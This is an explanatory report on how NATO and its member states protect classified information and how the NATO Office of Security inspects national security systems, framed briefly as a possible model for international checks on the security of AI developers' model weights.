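# NATO inspections of how member states protect classified information, and their use as a model for checking oversight of AI developers

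## NATO classified information and the bodies that protect it

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance of 32 states in Europe and North America. Its members plan their defence together, which requires them to share secrets such as war plans, intelligence assessments and the performance of weapons. They have had common rules for guarding this material since January 1950, when the parties to the North Atlantic Treaty adopted a security agreement. Each government applies the rules at home with its own officials. The NATO Office of Security, part of the alliance's civilian staff in Brussels, periodically visits member states to inspect how well they do so.

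The rules cover NATO classified information, meaning information marked as needing protection that NATO originated, or that a member gave to NATO or to another member for a NATO purpose. They don't cover a member's other secrets, even when it shares them with an ally. Bulgarian law, for example, forbids the exchange of classified information with another state unless the two have an agreement in force. *International Activities 2003-2010*, the Bulgarian State Commission on Information Security's account of its own work, lists 27 states with which Bulgaria had such agreements, including its NATO allies Norway, Poland and the United Kingdom.

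National documents can also become NATO information. When the United States releases one of its own documents to the alliance, only the copies sent to NATO get a NATO marking and enter NATO's system of control, according to the US Department of Defense's *NATO Security Briefing II*. The other copies remain US information, so the same text can be subject to two sets of rules. Officials must keep a record that someone authorised the release.

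### Levels, need-to-know and originator control

NATO sorts its classified information into four levels, according to the harm that disclosure would do.

| Level | Harm from unauthorised disclosure |
|---|---|
| COSMIC TOP SECRET | Exceptionally grave damage to NATO |
| NATO SECRET | Grave damage to NATO |
| NATO CONFIDENTIAL | Damage to NATO |
| NATO RESTRICTED | Detriment to NATO's interests or effectiveness |

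"COSMIC" simply shows that a top secret document belongs to NATO. ATOMAL, a further marking added to one of the three higher levels, identifies nuclear weapons information that members share within NATO under a separate agreement with its own, stricter rules.

Members have argued about the bottom level almost from the start. In January 1955 Norway proposed abolishing it, arguing that its definition and rules were too vague to improve security. Most of the other members disagreed, and Norway withdrew the proposal for the sake of unity. In 1957 Denmark proposed simplifying the levels, arguing that they encouraged officials to classify too much, but that proposal failed too. Overclassification matters in practice because each member has to protect every extra document in the system.

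To read anything classified NATO CONFIDENTIAL or above, a person needs a security clearance, which is a government's finding, after background checks, that the person is trustworthy. The person must also need the information for their work, a condition known as need-to-know. NATO's 1964 policy ruled out access "merely because a person occupies a particular position, however senior". Under that policy, a document's originator, or one of the addressees the originator had chosen, judged who needed it.

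Originator control goes further by letting whoever created the information decide how others may use it and pass it on. A state that receives a document may not lower its classification level, declassify it or give it to an outsider without the originator's consent. NATO has applied the rule even to unclassified documents. In February 2002 the NATO Office of Security refused a request for the alliance's security policy, which was unclassified, because only people with an official NATO purpose could have it. NATO also told its members to withhold their copies, and several governments then refused requests made under their national freedom-of-information laws. NATO has since made its security policy public.

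Originator control is a legal right that the originator has little physical means to enforce. Once another state holds a copy, the originator depends on that state's locks, staff and honesty.

### How a document reaches its reader

Suppose the British Ministry of Defence writes a paper on air defence for a NATO planning exercise, and an official in the Pentagon needs to read it. As the originator, the ministry classifies the paper NATO SECRET, chooses the recipients and hands the copies to a registry, an office that receives, records, distributes and accounts for classified documents.

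NATO's rules require registries for accountable information, meaning information at the two highest classification levels and anything marked ATOMAL. Each member has a central registry, which deals with NATO and the other members, and sub-registries below it. When Britain sends a document to the US Office of the Secretary of Defense, for example, the British registry records the copy and its destination. The Central United States Registry then receives it and passes it to the sub-registry that serves that office.

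From there the paper goes to a control point, a designated officer (with alternates) inside the part of the Pentagon where the reader works. The US Department of Defense's *AI 27* (2011), an internal instruction, makes the control point responsible for distributing the material on a need-to-know basis, which means either handing over the paper or refusing. If the ministry had classified the paper COSMIC TOP SECRET, or if it had carried the ATOMAL marking, it would have stopped one step earlier, because the instruction allows only the sub-registry and the central registry to process such documents. They must also account for these documents through periodic inventories.

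The reader might instead be an engineer at a defence company. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees the security of US defence contractors, runs a separate sub-registry for them. According to DCSA's *NATO Sub-Registry*, a company's control point has to:

- keep a log of accountable documents and records of the people who have access to NATO classified information;
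- take an inventory of all its NATO classified information and report the result every year, with spot checks in between;
- prepare a receipt when responsibility for a document changes hands, and a certificate when it destroys one;
- confirm, before anyone copies a document, that the work cannot do without the copy;
- report any loss or compromise, including a suspected one.

The sub-registry visits each control point every 24 months to check all this. These written duties don't show how well companies carry them out.

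The chain of signatures lets an investigator trace a missing document to the last person who held it. It does much less against a reader who photographs a page and returns the document on time, because the logs would still be in order. To guard against this, NATO relies on vetting, need-to-know rules, and the security of rooms and computer systems. An outsider cannot judge any of these from a registry's records.

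### Who answers to whom

The North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest political body, approves the alliance's security policy. Every member has a seat and the Council decides by consensus, so any one government can block a policy. The alliance adopted the current policy, C-M(2002)49, on 17 June 2002 to replace a text from 1955, and has revised it since.

The Security Committee brings together the members' security authorities, reviews the policy and approves the directives that spell it out. Bulgaria's State Commission on Information Security describes the committee as an advisory body to the Council. In the years the Commission covers, the Commission's chair attended as Bulgaria's senior representative, supported by two of its directors. The committee was chaired during those years by the director of the NATO Office of Security, which inspected the members' security authorities.

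The NATO Office of Security belongs to the International Staff, the civilian officials who support the Council and its committees (NATO, 2026). According to the NATO job notice *Head, Security and Awareness*, the office is one of the two pillars of the Joint Intelligence and Security Division, alongside intelligence. Its director is also NATO's Deputy Assistant Secretary General for Security and works under the Assistant Secretary General who leads the division. Above them are the Secretary General and, at the top, the Council.

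The same notice describes two different jobs. The office is responsible for the security of NATO's headquarters and headquarters staff, including those on mission abroad, and in that role it can act directly. For the member states, its task is "overall coordination", the phrase the Council used in 1955 when it gave the job to the office's predecessor, the Security Bureau.

Each member state has a national security authority, which is responsible for the security of NATO classified information in that state. In the United States the Secretary of Defense holds the role, while Bulgaria gave it to a commission, one of the few national security authorities led by several people. The older NATO policy required member states to provide for personnel screening, intelligence on espionage and sabotage, and advice to the government on threats. It also required an authority with the power to inspect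 other departments and investigate breaches, and it required national security authorities to report possible breaches to NATO.

A national body called the designated security authority applies NATO's industrial security rules to companies. In some states, the national security authority fills this role. Because national laws on industrial security differ, officials set up an informal forum in 1985, the Multinational Industrial Security Working Group, to compare them and recommend common procedures. Around 2010, its participants were 27 NATO and EU members and Switzerland, according to the State Commission on Information Security.

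A national security authority answers to its own government, not to the NATO Office of Security, whose director cannot order it to change a lock or withdraw a clearance. The two lines of authority meet only in the Security Committee and the Council, where the governments being inspected have authority over the inspectors.

A control officer looks after the documents in one office, a sub-registry checks the control officers, and the national security authority is responsible for the whole system. Because of this division of labour, and because they could not look into every safe, NATO's inspectors from Brussels review the national system by checking how well the state supervises others.

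### Why one weak member harms the rest

NATO members hold copies of one another's secrets, so a spy who wants a British plan can go after whichever holder guards its copy worst, without having to break into the British ministry.

As an invented example, suppose that all 32 members hold a copy of a document and that each has a 1 per cent chance of losing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them loses it is 1 − 0.99³², or about 27.5 per cent. If the originator makes its own security perfect, that chance falls only to 26.8 per cent. If one member's risk rises to 20 per cent and the others stay at 1 per cent, it climbs to about 41 per cent. The real risk is smaller because need-to-know rules keep most documents from most members, but the same pattern holds. Once an originator's own security is good enough, it gains more from an ally's improvement than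 from improving further itself.

The ally has less reason to make that improvement, because it pays for the vetting, guards and secure rooms, while much of the damage from a leak falls on the state that originated the secret. The originator also can't easily tell that something is wrong, because copying a document leaves the original in place, and the theft may be discovered years later or never.

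Early on, American officials wanted Britain to adopt positive vetting, in which investigators actively look into the background of anyone who will handle secrets. The British government found the method distasteful and doubted that it worked. It agreed to adopt it in 1952, after the diplomats Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean had defected to the Soviet Union and Washington had made clear that Britain would get no information on nuclear weapons unless it did so. The government conceded that positive vetting was "alien to our traditional practices".

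Washington could insist because it had something London badly wanted. A small ally has no such leverage over a large one. Checking each other in pairs would also take far more work. If each of the 32 members reviewed every other, the alliance would need 992 reviews, while a common office needs 32. A common standard, checked by one office for all members, gives each of them some assurance about places where its own officials have no right to go.

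Governments may come to want the same assurance about artificial intelligence. A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained system, and anyone who copies them can run it. A theft from a developer in one country can therefore put people in every other country at risk. A foreign government has no right to enter that developer's data centre, just as it has no right to enter an ally's registry, so it would have to rely on the developer's home state to supervise the developer.

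## Where NATO's power to inspect member states comes from

NATO's inspectors work under the North Atlantic Council's security policy, a policy that member governments can amend among themselves without ratification. The treaty under which members protect one another's secrets contains no explicit right to inspect a member state. The power to inspect dates from 1952, before the current treaty and policy, and over the next few years the governments that created it decided that it would carry little authority.

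### What the treaty and the policy provide

The allies concluded the treaty, the Agreement for the Security of Information, in 1997 to replace their security agreement of the early 1950s. Article 2 requires each state to set up a national security authority for NATO activities and to adopt security standards that ensure a common degree of protection. Article 4 requires the Secretary General to ensure that NATO itself applies the Agreement. Under Article 9 a state can leave on a year's notice, but it keeps the obligations it has already taken on, which presumably include guarding the documents it still holds.

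So each government is responsible for protecting classified information in its own territory, and the Secretary General is responsible for protecting it in NATO's own offices and commands. Neither Article 2 nor Article 4 appoints anyone to check whether a government is doing so.

A lawyer could argue that Article 2 implies such a check, because no state can establish that protection is "common" by looking only at itself. But governments could make the comparison without NATO, by exchanging written reports or visiting one another. Article 4 also counts against the argument, because its drafters gave the Secretary General a supervisory duty but confined it to NATO itself.

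The explicit power to inspect comes from paragraph 9(f) of Enclosure B to the Council's policy, C-M(2002)49-REV1 of November 2020. That paragraph makes the NATO Office of Security responsible for periodic inspections of the "security systems" that protect NATO classified information in member nations. Because the Council decides by consensus, every government has accepted it. No article of the Agreement expressly obliges a state to admit inspectors, but a state that refused them would break a policy it had agreed to, and might find it hard to convince its allies that it was meeting Article 2.

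The term "security systems" refers to whole national arrangements, each including the authority in charge, its rules and its own checks on the offices below it. If inspectors find a document missing from one registry, the loss is evidence about the whole arrangement, and they would want to know whether the national authority would have found it without them. The wording does not entitle them to enter any particular building, so they depend on the host state to show them a given safe. It also does not cover the state's own secrets, even those kept in the same safe as NATO's.

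For nuclear weapons information, the treaty itself sets more of the rules. Article V of NATO's agreement on atomic information, published by the Latvian legal portal Likumi.lv, puts the security programme "in all NATO military and civilian elements" under the Council's authority. Neither NATO nor any member may apply looser standards than those in force when the agreement took effect. But Article V leaves the procedures to separate "agreed security arrangements", so the treaty again does not specify who may visit whom.

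### How three allies surveyed one another

The United States, Britain and France tried inspecting each other before NATO had any inspectors. They already dominated the alliance's security rules through the Standing Group, a military executive body on which only they sat. By April 1950, the group had a Security Coordinating Committee staffed by experts from the three countries, according to NATO's guide to the group's records, *Organization of the Standing Group, 1949-1952*.

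In July 1950 the Standing Group's senior officers agreed that their planning papers should not seem to dictate to other nations. They would set out principles and then ask each country "awkward questions", so that it could not hide its weaknesses. They were discussing defence plans, but anyone who wanted to check how an ally handled secrets also had to be tactful.

The survey was a separate arrangement among the three governments. On 4 June 1951 a joint working group approved principles and standards for protecting secrets, after comparing the three countries' regulations. The governments accepted them through an exchange of notes. In the autumn of 1952 the group travelled to each capital to hear what had changed and to visit sites, including some it had not seen before. The Tripartite Security Working Group (1952) described the visits in a report dated 8 December, which the US National Security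 Agency declassified in 2014.

| Host | Dates in 1952 | Some of the places visited |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27–31 October | A civilian and a military security agency, an aircraft plant, an electronics plant |
| United Kingdom | 12–18 November | The War Office registry, a Royal Air Force station, the Gloster and Bristol aircraft factories |
| France | 21–28 November | The national police headquarters, a flight-test field, the Hispano factory |

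Each host explained its system and then showed its guests around. The British presentations covered the vetting of staff, the security of factories and police dogs for guarding sites too large to fence or patrol properly. British officials also described positive vetting, which they had just introduced for the most sensitive posts. A candidate filled in a questionnaire and named two referees, and the department checked the candidate's official records. If doubts remained, investigators made enquiries in the field.

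The French had more awkward things to explain, including the lack of any law allowing the government to dismiss officers or civil servants for their political opinions. This worried allies who feared Communist sympathisers in the ministries. The prime minister had therefore written to the ministries in January 1952, telling them to use whatever existing rules they could against people they considered subversive, and to move those the rules didn't cover out of positions of trust. The minister concerned decided each case, and the armed forces' security service could only give an opinion.

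All three governments reported changes since 1951. France had created a permanent committee to coordinate security across its ministries and had extended its criminal law on state security to protect the other NATO powers. The United States had issued uniform minimum rules for classified information across its departments. It could also remove officials more easily on loyalty grounds, because a reasonable doubt was now enough. Britain had committed to checking everyone with access above the lowest classification level against its Security Service's records. It was now vetting people about a third faster than when the group first met.

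The British change is the best evidence that the survey had some effect, because British officials traced it to their acceptance of the 1951 report. The other changes are harder to attribute. Washington had domestic reasons to tighten its loyalty rules, and Britain had adopted positive vetting under American pressure. The survey was also gentle. The hosts presented their own systems, and each visit lasted about a week. But the group's report did include a commentary on each country's performance and recommendations.

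The method suited three large powers that all had secrets to share with each other. It would have been clumsy for an alliance that by then had 14 members, and the smaller members had little reason to let those three powers inspect them.

### A bureau that could examine but not command

The military chiefs of staff of every member country except Iceland, which had no chief of staff, signed NATO's first security agreement, of January 1950. They promised to maintain one another's classifications and accepted originator control. Within two years, the member countries and NATO's own agencies had found that the accompanying regulations needed revision. NATO's *Security Documents, 1952-1958*, an archive guide that consultants later compiled from the committee records, covers what followed.

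Revised rules issued in April 1952 did not settle who would run the system. In July a working group proposed two bodies. A Security Committee, with every member represented, would advise the Council on policy. A Security Bureau would work under the committee and carry out "periodic examinations" of the NATO security system in national and international civil agencies. It would report the results to the committee, which could recommend policy changes to the Council. The Council approved the plan in August, and both bodies were created in October. The power to inspect member states began with this decision about NATO's organisation.

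The plan did not cover the armed forces. The Standing Group remained responsible for security inside NATO's military organisation, so the new civilian Bureau initially oversaw only part of the alliance's security work.

In June 1953 the Council placed the Bureau under NATO's international secretariat and narrowed its remit. The Bureau would examine both the NATO and COSMIC security systems in international agencies, but only the COSMIC system in national agencies. COSMIC covered more then than it does now, because the marking could also appear on secret, confidential and restricted documents. But the new terms still left part of a ministry's NATO system outside the Bureau's remit.

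The first head of the Bureau was J. Brunet, an assistant commissioner of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. He also chaired the Security Committee, as the director of the NATO Office of Security did half a century later.

In October 1954, West Germany was negotiating its entry into NATO, and its delegates needed to see classified papers. NATO let them do so once the head of the German delegation had promised in writing to follow the security rules. The working group that devised this arrangement recommended that the Security Committee later consider whether to inspect German security as well. West Germany joined in 1955 and signed the security agreement. The recommendation resembles NATO's present surveys of non-NATO states, in which an inspection can be a condition of access to classified information.

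Members were more guarded about inspections of themselves. In early 1955 they completely rewrote the security rules and made them stricter, partly because the United States would not bring into force a planned agreement to give them atomic information until they had done so. The Council adopted the new text, C-M(55)15, on 2 March 1955 and approved the draft atomic agreement at the same meeting. To make sure that the Security Bureau's officials could not give orders inside member states, the Council also recorded that one paragraph about the Bureau did not give it "an executive or other authority within national systems".

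The Council also decided that documents below top secret would no longer carry the COSMIC marking, so from then on COSMIC registries were for top secret documents.

### Who inspected whom, and how often

C-M(55)15 remained the basic text for 47 years, and the Security Committee worked out the inspection routine under it. In October 1956 the Bureau's new head, D. L. Stewart, proposed that national security authorities inspect the secondary registries in their own countries and send the results to the Bureau. The Bureau's staff would visit each country to inspect the main registry and maintain links with the people there, which Stewart regarded as highly valuable. They would cover the whole NATO area about once every two years. The committee accepted the proposal at once.

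Under rules from February 1957, national authorities had to inspect their COSMIC sub-registries every year, and their central registry in any year when the Bureau did not. For example, if the Bureau inspected a country's central registry in 1957, the national authority would inspect it in 1958 and the Bureau would return in 1959. The national authority would inspect the sub-registries in all three years.

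These rules don't prove that anyone kept to the timetable, but their design has lasted. From 1956 each national authority both carried out inspections and was inspected itself, and the Bureau relied on reports from the authorities it was judging. It had few staff and a dozen or so countries to cover, so it could hardly have managed without those reports. A weak authority could send in reassuring reports, and a visit to the central registry would not necessarily reveal that they were misleading.

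The division between civilian and military security caused more trouble. Some countries ran their COSMIC central registry as a military office, which put it outside the Bureau's remit. The committee decided that the Bureau would inspect the main civilian sub-registry in those countries instead, and asked it to explore joint inspections with the Standing Group. The two sides agreed on a division of responsibility in 1958. The committee adopted it as policy but recognised the Central United States Registry as an exception, because it was inside the Department of Defense and its staff were all military.

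The Bureau's access to companies explicitly depended on the member state's consent. In March 1958 the Council adopted security principles for industry. Three months later the United States drew the committee's attention to security in coordinated production and scientific cooperation. The committee concluded that the Bureau should be able to ask a member state to arrange a visit to a factory, or to any other establishment outside government that handled NATO classified information. The Bureau then listed the points to examine on such visits, and the committee approved the list in October. The member state had therefore also helped to decide in advance what the visitors would examine.

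### From the 1955 rules to the 2020 policy

By late 1958 the 1955 text had so many amendments that the Security Bureau issued a new edition. More revisions followed, and by the 1970s the NATO Office of Security had taken over the Bureau's functions.

The amendments that the Council approved in November 1974 were mostly about computers. Under the replacement pages for *Security Within the North Atlantic Treaty Organization* (C-M(55)15), operators had to check a computer's security features as often as possible after it entered service. NATO's own commands and agencies had to do so at least once a year, but member states had no such minimum. The rules on buying and installing computers applied only to systems that NATO operated, although any computer connected to a NATO system had to meet the common requirements. For documents classified NATO SECRET, however, the Council required both member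 states and NATO bodies to set up their own controls, including periodic inspections.

Governments could also consent to a revision by saying nothing. In July 1980 the acting Secretary General, Rinaldo Petrignani, sent the members further amendments that the Security Committee had agreed. If nobody objected or commented by 5 September, he would assume that the Council approved. *Security Within the North Atlantic Treaty Organization* (Petrignani, 1980) lists the main changes, which included replacing the phrase "Communist countries" with "countries with special security risks" and adding rules on storage and staff travel. None of these main changes concerned inspections. The Council approved the amendments, and NATO told holders of the text to insert the new pages and destroy the old ones.

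Some of the 1980 provisions nevertheless show how much the system depended on national authorities. These authorities decided which locks, safes and alarms were good enough for NATO documents, and they certified the strong rooms. An inspector from Brussels who found a poor safe would therefore be questioning a national authority's own approval. National authorities could also overrule NATO managers on staff travel. The head of a NATO command could refuse a staff member permission to travel to a risky country, but could not grant it if the traveller's national authority had recommended refusal.

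The 2002 policy replaced C-M(55)15 entirely, and the November 2020 revision contains the current paragraph 9(f). The scope of inspection is now much wider than in 1953, when the Council limited the Bureau to the COSMIC system in national civil agencies. The current paragraph refers to the security systems for NATO classified information in member nations, with no restriction to top secret papers or civilian offices.

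The inspectors' authority has not grown in the same way. Paragraph 9(f) provides for inspections but gives the NATO Office of Security no power to order a member state to act on the findings. A government would therefore have little need to cite the Council's statement of March 1955, and could not simply cite it as a current rule because it concerned a text that is no longer in force.

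## What the inspectors examine in a member state

Member states do most of the inspecting themselves. The Council's policy, C-M(2002)49, makes each national security authority responsible for periodic inspections of every organisation in its country that holds NATO classified information. Organisations that hold COSMIC TOP SECRET or ATOMAL material must be inspected at least every 24 months, unless the NATO Office of Security has inspected them in that period. NATO's own inspectors therefore check how the national authority supervises these organisations.

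NATO publishes the main directives that members have to follow, but it does not publish a checklist for the inspections, so outsiders can only infer which tests an inspector would apply.

### The state's own inspections

In 1957 national authorities had to inspect their COSMIC sub-registries every year, whereas the minimum is now once every two years. The policy sets no fixed interval for organisations that hold nothing above NATO SECRET and no ATOMAL material.

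The exception for places that NATO has inspected saves a ministry from two similar visits in quick succession, but it also means that the national authority may have done no recent work there for anyone to judge. NATO's inspectors could test the authority better at a site it had visited a few months earlier, because they could compare the authority's report with their own findings.

Member states can have several layers below the national authority, as the United States does with its central registry, sub-registries and control points. DCSA's sub-registry visits contractors' control points every 24 months. The rules are stricter inside the Pentagon, where the sub-registry for the Office of the Secretary of Defense must inspect each of its control points every 18 months and take an annual inventory of their COSMIC and ATOMAL documents, as the central registry requires. It also receives a monthly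 list of staff with access to NATO SECRET, COSMIC or ATOMAL information, so it can check a control point's access records without visiting.

An inspector from Brussels could start at the top of this chain by asking the central registry for a list of sub-registries, then ask one of those for its last two reports on a particular control point. The dates show whether the inspections happened on time, and the contents may show whether anyone fixed the problems found. For example, if two reports 18 months apart describe the same broken lock, nobody has acted on the first inspection.

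In the American chain, the Secretary of Defense is the national security authority, so the Defense Department supervises many of its own offices, a weakness that paperwork alone won't reveal. Other states avoid this by giving the job to a separate body, as Bulgaria did, but such a body may find it harder to make a powerful ministry listen. NATO's rules allow either arrangement.

The Security Committee has detailed the policy in five directives, each covering one field. Bulgaria's State Commission on Information Security includes all five directives in its published list of NATO rules.

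| Field | Directive | Evidence an inspector could ask for (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | AC/35-D/2000 | Clearance dates, signed briefings, notices of withdrawn clearances |
| Physical security | AC/35-D/2001 | Entry records, escort arrangements, the rooms themselves |
| Documents | AC/35-D/2002 | Registers, receipts, inventories, destruction certificates |
| Industry | AC/35-D/2003 | Company clearances, ownership reports, contract clauses |
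| Computer and communication systems | AC/35-D/2004 | Approvals, user lists, audit results |

### Personnel clearances

A Portuguese official who gives a secret to a Latvian colleague has to trust Latvia's vetting. NATO's *Directive on Personnel Security* (2020) therefore sets a minimum standard for vetting. For access to NATO CONFIDENTIAL and NATO SECRET, it must cover the past five years of the person's life, or the time since they turned 18 if that is shorter. The person fills in a questionnaire, and investigators verify their identity and nationality and check security and criminal records.

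For COSMIC TOP SECRET, the investigation normally goes back ten years and also covers finances, education, employment and any military service. Investigators must interview people who can give an unbiased account of the candidate. Oddly, a state that conducts these interviews may go back only seven years, even though the interviews are already required. An inspector who found a seven-year investigation would want to see a record of the interviews.

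A clearance can last up to ten years at NATO CONFIDENTIAL and NATO SECRET, and up to seven at COSMIC TOP SECRET. Its holder also needs a security briefing and must acknowledge their responsibilities, in writing or in some other way that they can't later deny. An inspector could easily check all this by picking 20 names from a registry's access list and asking for the date and level of each clearance and the signed acknowledgement. If an officer read a COSMIC TOP SECRET paper in October 2026 on a clearance granted in June 2019, the dates would show that the clearance had passed its seven-year limit.

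The decision to grant the clearance is much harder to review. NATO lists 14 factors for the authority to weigh, including contact with spies, lies on the questionnaire, heavy drinking, unexplained wealth and illness that impairs judgement. The authority weighs them under national law, and it may clear someone who shows signs of vulnerability, such as debt, if the person's loyalty and reliability are otherwise undisputed. Two states could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same indebted officer and both comply with NATO's rules. The inspectors could establish that someone had looked at the debts, but they would have little basis for calling either decision wrong.

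Inspectors could learn more from what happens after a state grants a clearance. When a state revokes, suspends or changes a clearance, it must tell everyone who received confirmation of the clearance. An inspector could choose a few revoked clearances and ask to see the notices. This would be a good test because a failure might otherwise go unnoticed, and a NATO command that never received the notice would keep admitting the person to meetings.

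Managers also have to reconsider whether a post needs its level of clearance whenever the clearance comes up for renewal or someone new takes the post. If every post in a ministry has needed COSMIC TOP SECRET clearance for 20 years, its managers have probably skipped that step. National law determines the access of ministers, members of parliament and judges, so an inspector could expect them to have a briefing and a need to know, but not necessarily a clearance.

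### Physical security

NATO divides the places where people handle its more sensitive information into two classes. Entering a Class I security area in effect gives a person access to the information. In a Class II area, locked containers or other internal controls keep the information from people inside, but only people with a clearance may enter alone. NATO's *Directive on Classified Project and Industrial Security* (2015) applies this rule to contracts. Everyone else needs an escort, or the site needs equivalent controls. If neither is feasible, the invitation to bid must state that the workers need clearances when the job starts.

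The obvious evidence is the entry record, which an inspector could compare with the list of cleared staff. Suppose a cleaning firm's badge opens a registry's door at 6 a.m. every day, three hours before the registry's staff arrive. The cleaners may have clearances, or a guard may go round with them. If the ministry can show neither, it has been breaking the rule every morning, and the national authority's last report should have mentioned it.

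Physical security is also the field where a visit reveals the most beyond what the paperwork shows. Inspectors can see that a false ceiling runs above a partition wall, or that staff have propped a door open in hot weather. With the host's agreement, they could set off an alarm and time the guards' response. Few other tests measure so directly whether a protection works, rather than whether someone has approved it.

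### Documents

An inspector could test a registry's records of accountable documents in two ways, and a registry could pass either test and fail the other. The inspector could start from a record of dispatch and look for the document, which will reveal losses. The inspector could also take a document from the safe and look for its entry in the register, which will reveal papers that nobody recorded, including unauthorised copies.

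The totals also provide a quick check. Suppose a sub-registry starts the year with 412 accountable documents, receives 96, makes 3 authorised copies, forwards 58 and destroys 71. It should then hold 412 + 96 + 3 − 58 − 71 = 382. If the staff count 381, one document is missing or one entry is wrong. A count of 382 is reassuring but not conclusive, because a missing document and an unrecorded copy would cancel each other out.

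Inspectors learn more by following a single document, though this takes longer. In a hypothetical example, NATO headquarters sends copy 7 of a COSMIC TOP SECRET assessment to a member state, whose defence ministry destroys it 14 months later.

| Date | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2025 | The state's central registry receives copy 7 | Receipt returned to NATO headquarters |
| 5 March 2025 | The defence ministry's sub-registry takes it over | Receipt returned to the central registry |
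| 11 March 2025 | A colonel reads it | Access record |
| 2 April 2025 | A civilian analyst reads it | Access record |
| 15 December 2025 | The sub-registry counts its documents | Annual inventory, listing copy 7 |
| 20 May 2026 | The sub-registry destroys it | Destruction certificate |

An inspector who arrives in October 2026 should start with the headquarters' record of dispatch, because the state being inspected can't alter it. The record gives the document's copy number and page count, which should match those on the receipts from the central registry and the ministry. If the central registry's receipt is in order but the ministry's is missing, the central registry is still responsible for the document.

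The inspector next checks the access record and asks for the two readers' clearances. The colonel's clearance, issued in January 2018, reached its seven-year limit in January 2025, and nobody renewed it. The colonel therefore had no valid clearance when opening the file two months later, although every signature in the chain is genuine and the document was never lost. The analyst's clearance is valid, but the inspector still needs to find out why the analyst needed the assessment, which their manager should be able to explain.

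The inventory and the certificate are useful mainly as checks on each other. The inventory lists copy 7 in the safe in December 2025, and the certificate records its destruction in May 2026, so they agree. If the certificate were dated October 2025, one record would have to be false, most likely because someone had copied the inventory from the previous year's list without opening the safe. Even a consistent certificate shows only that somebody signed it. A witness's signature makes it more credible, because two people would have had to lie or be careless for it to be false.

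Suppose, finally, that the national authority had inspected this sub-registry in August 2025 and reported that its records were in good order, even though it could have found the colonel's expired clearance. This failure would be the most important finding for a review of the national system, because it would raise doubts about the authority's reports on all its other registries. The inspector would want to know whether the authority's staff ever compare access records with clearance dates or only check that the records exist.

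### Computer and communication systems

Much of this chain does not apply to computer files. A user can open a file without asking a registry clerk, and a copy takes up no space in a safe. NATO's *Primary Directive on CIS Security* (2024) instead relies on controlling the communication and information system (CIS) that holds the file.

The main control is accreditation, a formal finding that a system protects NATO information as the rules require and that the remaining risk is acceptable. For a national system, a national accreditation authority or its delegate makes this finding, and its role must be separate from the roles of those who build, own and run the system. So here too NATO's inspectors would be examining another body's approval. NATO gives more of the process in a separate management directive, AC/35-D/2005.

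The accreditation statement must specify what would require a new accreditation. An inspector could compare its date with the record of later changes. If a ministry connected the system to another network in April, relying on a statement from January, someone should have asked whether the statement still held. Inspectors should also look closely at interim accreditations, which must list the conditions that apply and the work still to be done. If an interim accreditation has been running for four years with the same work outstanding, that suggests the authority has stopped pressing for the work to be finished.

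A system that handles information classified NATO CONFIDENTIAL or above must also operate in one or more of four modes, which differ in what the system's users have in common.

| Mode | Does every user have clearance for the highest level on the system? | Does every user need to know everything on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | Yes | Yes |
| System high | Yes | No; informal approval may be enough for access |
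| Compartmented | Yes | No; access needs formal authorisation |
| Multi-level | No | No |

An inspector reads the list of users differently depending on the system's mode of operation. If even one user of a dedicated system works on an unrelated subject, the system isn't operating as approved. A multi-level system that has users with no clearance at all would break the rules if it held any COSMIC TOP SECRET file.

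Each organisation's security officer for these systems must make sure there is a record of all authorised users and what each may do. An inspector could compare this record with the existing accounts. Mismatches will often be accounts of people who have left, which are useful to an intruder because nobody is watching them. The officer must also make sure that someone regularly examines the logs of what users and the system have done. A message asking a user to explain a large download at 2 a.m., together with the user's reply, would be better evidence of this than a full log, which shows only that the software is recording.

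System administrators are a particular concern because they have legitimate privileges and time to exploit them. NATO requires adequate separation between administrators and security staff, and among administrators with different jobs. But an organisation's leadership may, in coordination with the security authority, give all the security staff roles to one person, depending on the organisation's circumstances and mission. An inspector could ask which people, whatever their formal role, can delete the record of their own actions, because the log offers little protection against them.

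National authorities can use several kinds of audit, including interviews, vulnerability scans and penetration tests, in which authorized specialists try to break in. The accreditation authority may bring in trusted private auditors, and it must review and approve the plan for fixing any weakness an audit uncovers. NATO's inspectors could follow one serious finding from the audit report to the plan to proof of the repair. Whether a state would let the inspectors scan its network themselves depends on how far it will let foreigners into its systems.

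System operators must also keep current lists of the software, firmware and hardware in each system. An inspector could check a list by asking which machines have a flaw that became public the month before. An operator with an up-to-date list could answer within an hour, while one who kept a list only to satisfy auditors might need weeks.

Some requirements bind NATO's own bodies but not its members. NATO bodies must give users security training at least once a year and test their recovery plans at least every two years, but NATO only recommends these frequencies to member states. Its inspectors could point out that a ministry had gone five years without testing its recovery plan, but they couldn't call the missed two-year interval a breach.

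### Industry

Companies build the weapons and write much of the software, so they hold NATO secrets as well. The industrial directive requires the national security authority or the designated security authority to have the power to make its security requirements binding on contractors and the right to inspect and approve what they do. An inspector could start by checking the national law and the standard contract. If neither gives the authority the right to enter a factory, even good staff can't do the authority's job.

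A company needs a facility security clearance before it can have a contract involving information at NATO CONFIDENTIAL or above. NATO requires the authority to assess:

- the company's integrity;
- the clearances of its owners, directors, managers and employees who need access or supervise the work;
- foreign ownership, control or influence, and how to limit any risk from it;
- the security arrangements at the site.

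Of the things the authority checks about a company, ownership is the most likely to change without anyone visiting the site. In a hypothetical case, a foreign investment fund buys 30 per cent of a radar manufacturer in February. The company's facility security officer, the employee responsible for protecting NATO classified information there, has to report the change to the authority, which decides whether the purchase is a threat and what to do about it. In many countries an inspector could find the purchase date in a public company register and ask when the authority heard about it. If the authority first heard in September, from a newspaper, its arrangements for receiving such reports have failed, even if the fund turns out to be harmless.

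The facility security officer works for the company but has to report suspected espionage, lost documents and other embarrassing incidents to the government. NATO tries to give the officer some standing by requiring that they be a member of management or report directly to one. An inspector could ask when the officer last reported something the company would have preferred to keep quiet. A company that has reported no incidents in ten years may be very careful, or its officer may have learned not to ask about them.

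Contracts leave records that are easier to check. A firm without a facility clearance may bid if it doesn't need to hold or produce information at NATO CONFIDENTIAL or above at its own premises during the bidding. The contracting authority can't award it the contract until the national authority confirms that the firm has the clearance. Losing bidders have 15 working days after hearing the result to return any classified papers they received. An inspector could take one contract from the previous year, compare the award date with the clearance date, and ask for the losing bidders' receipts.

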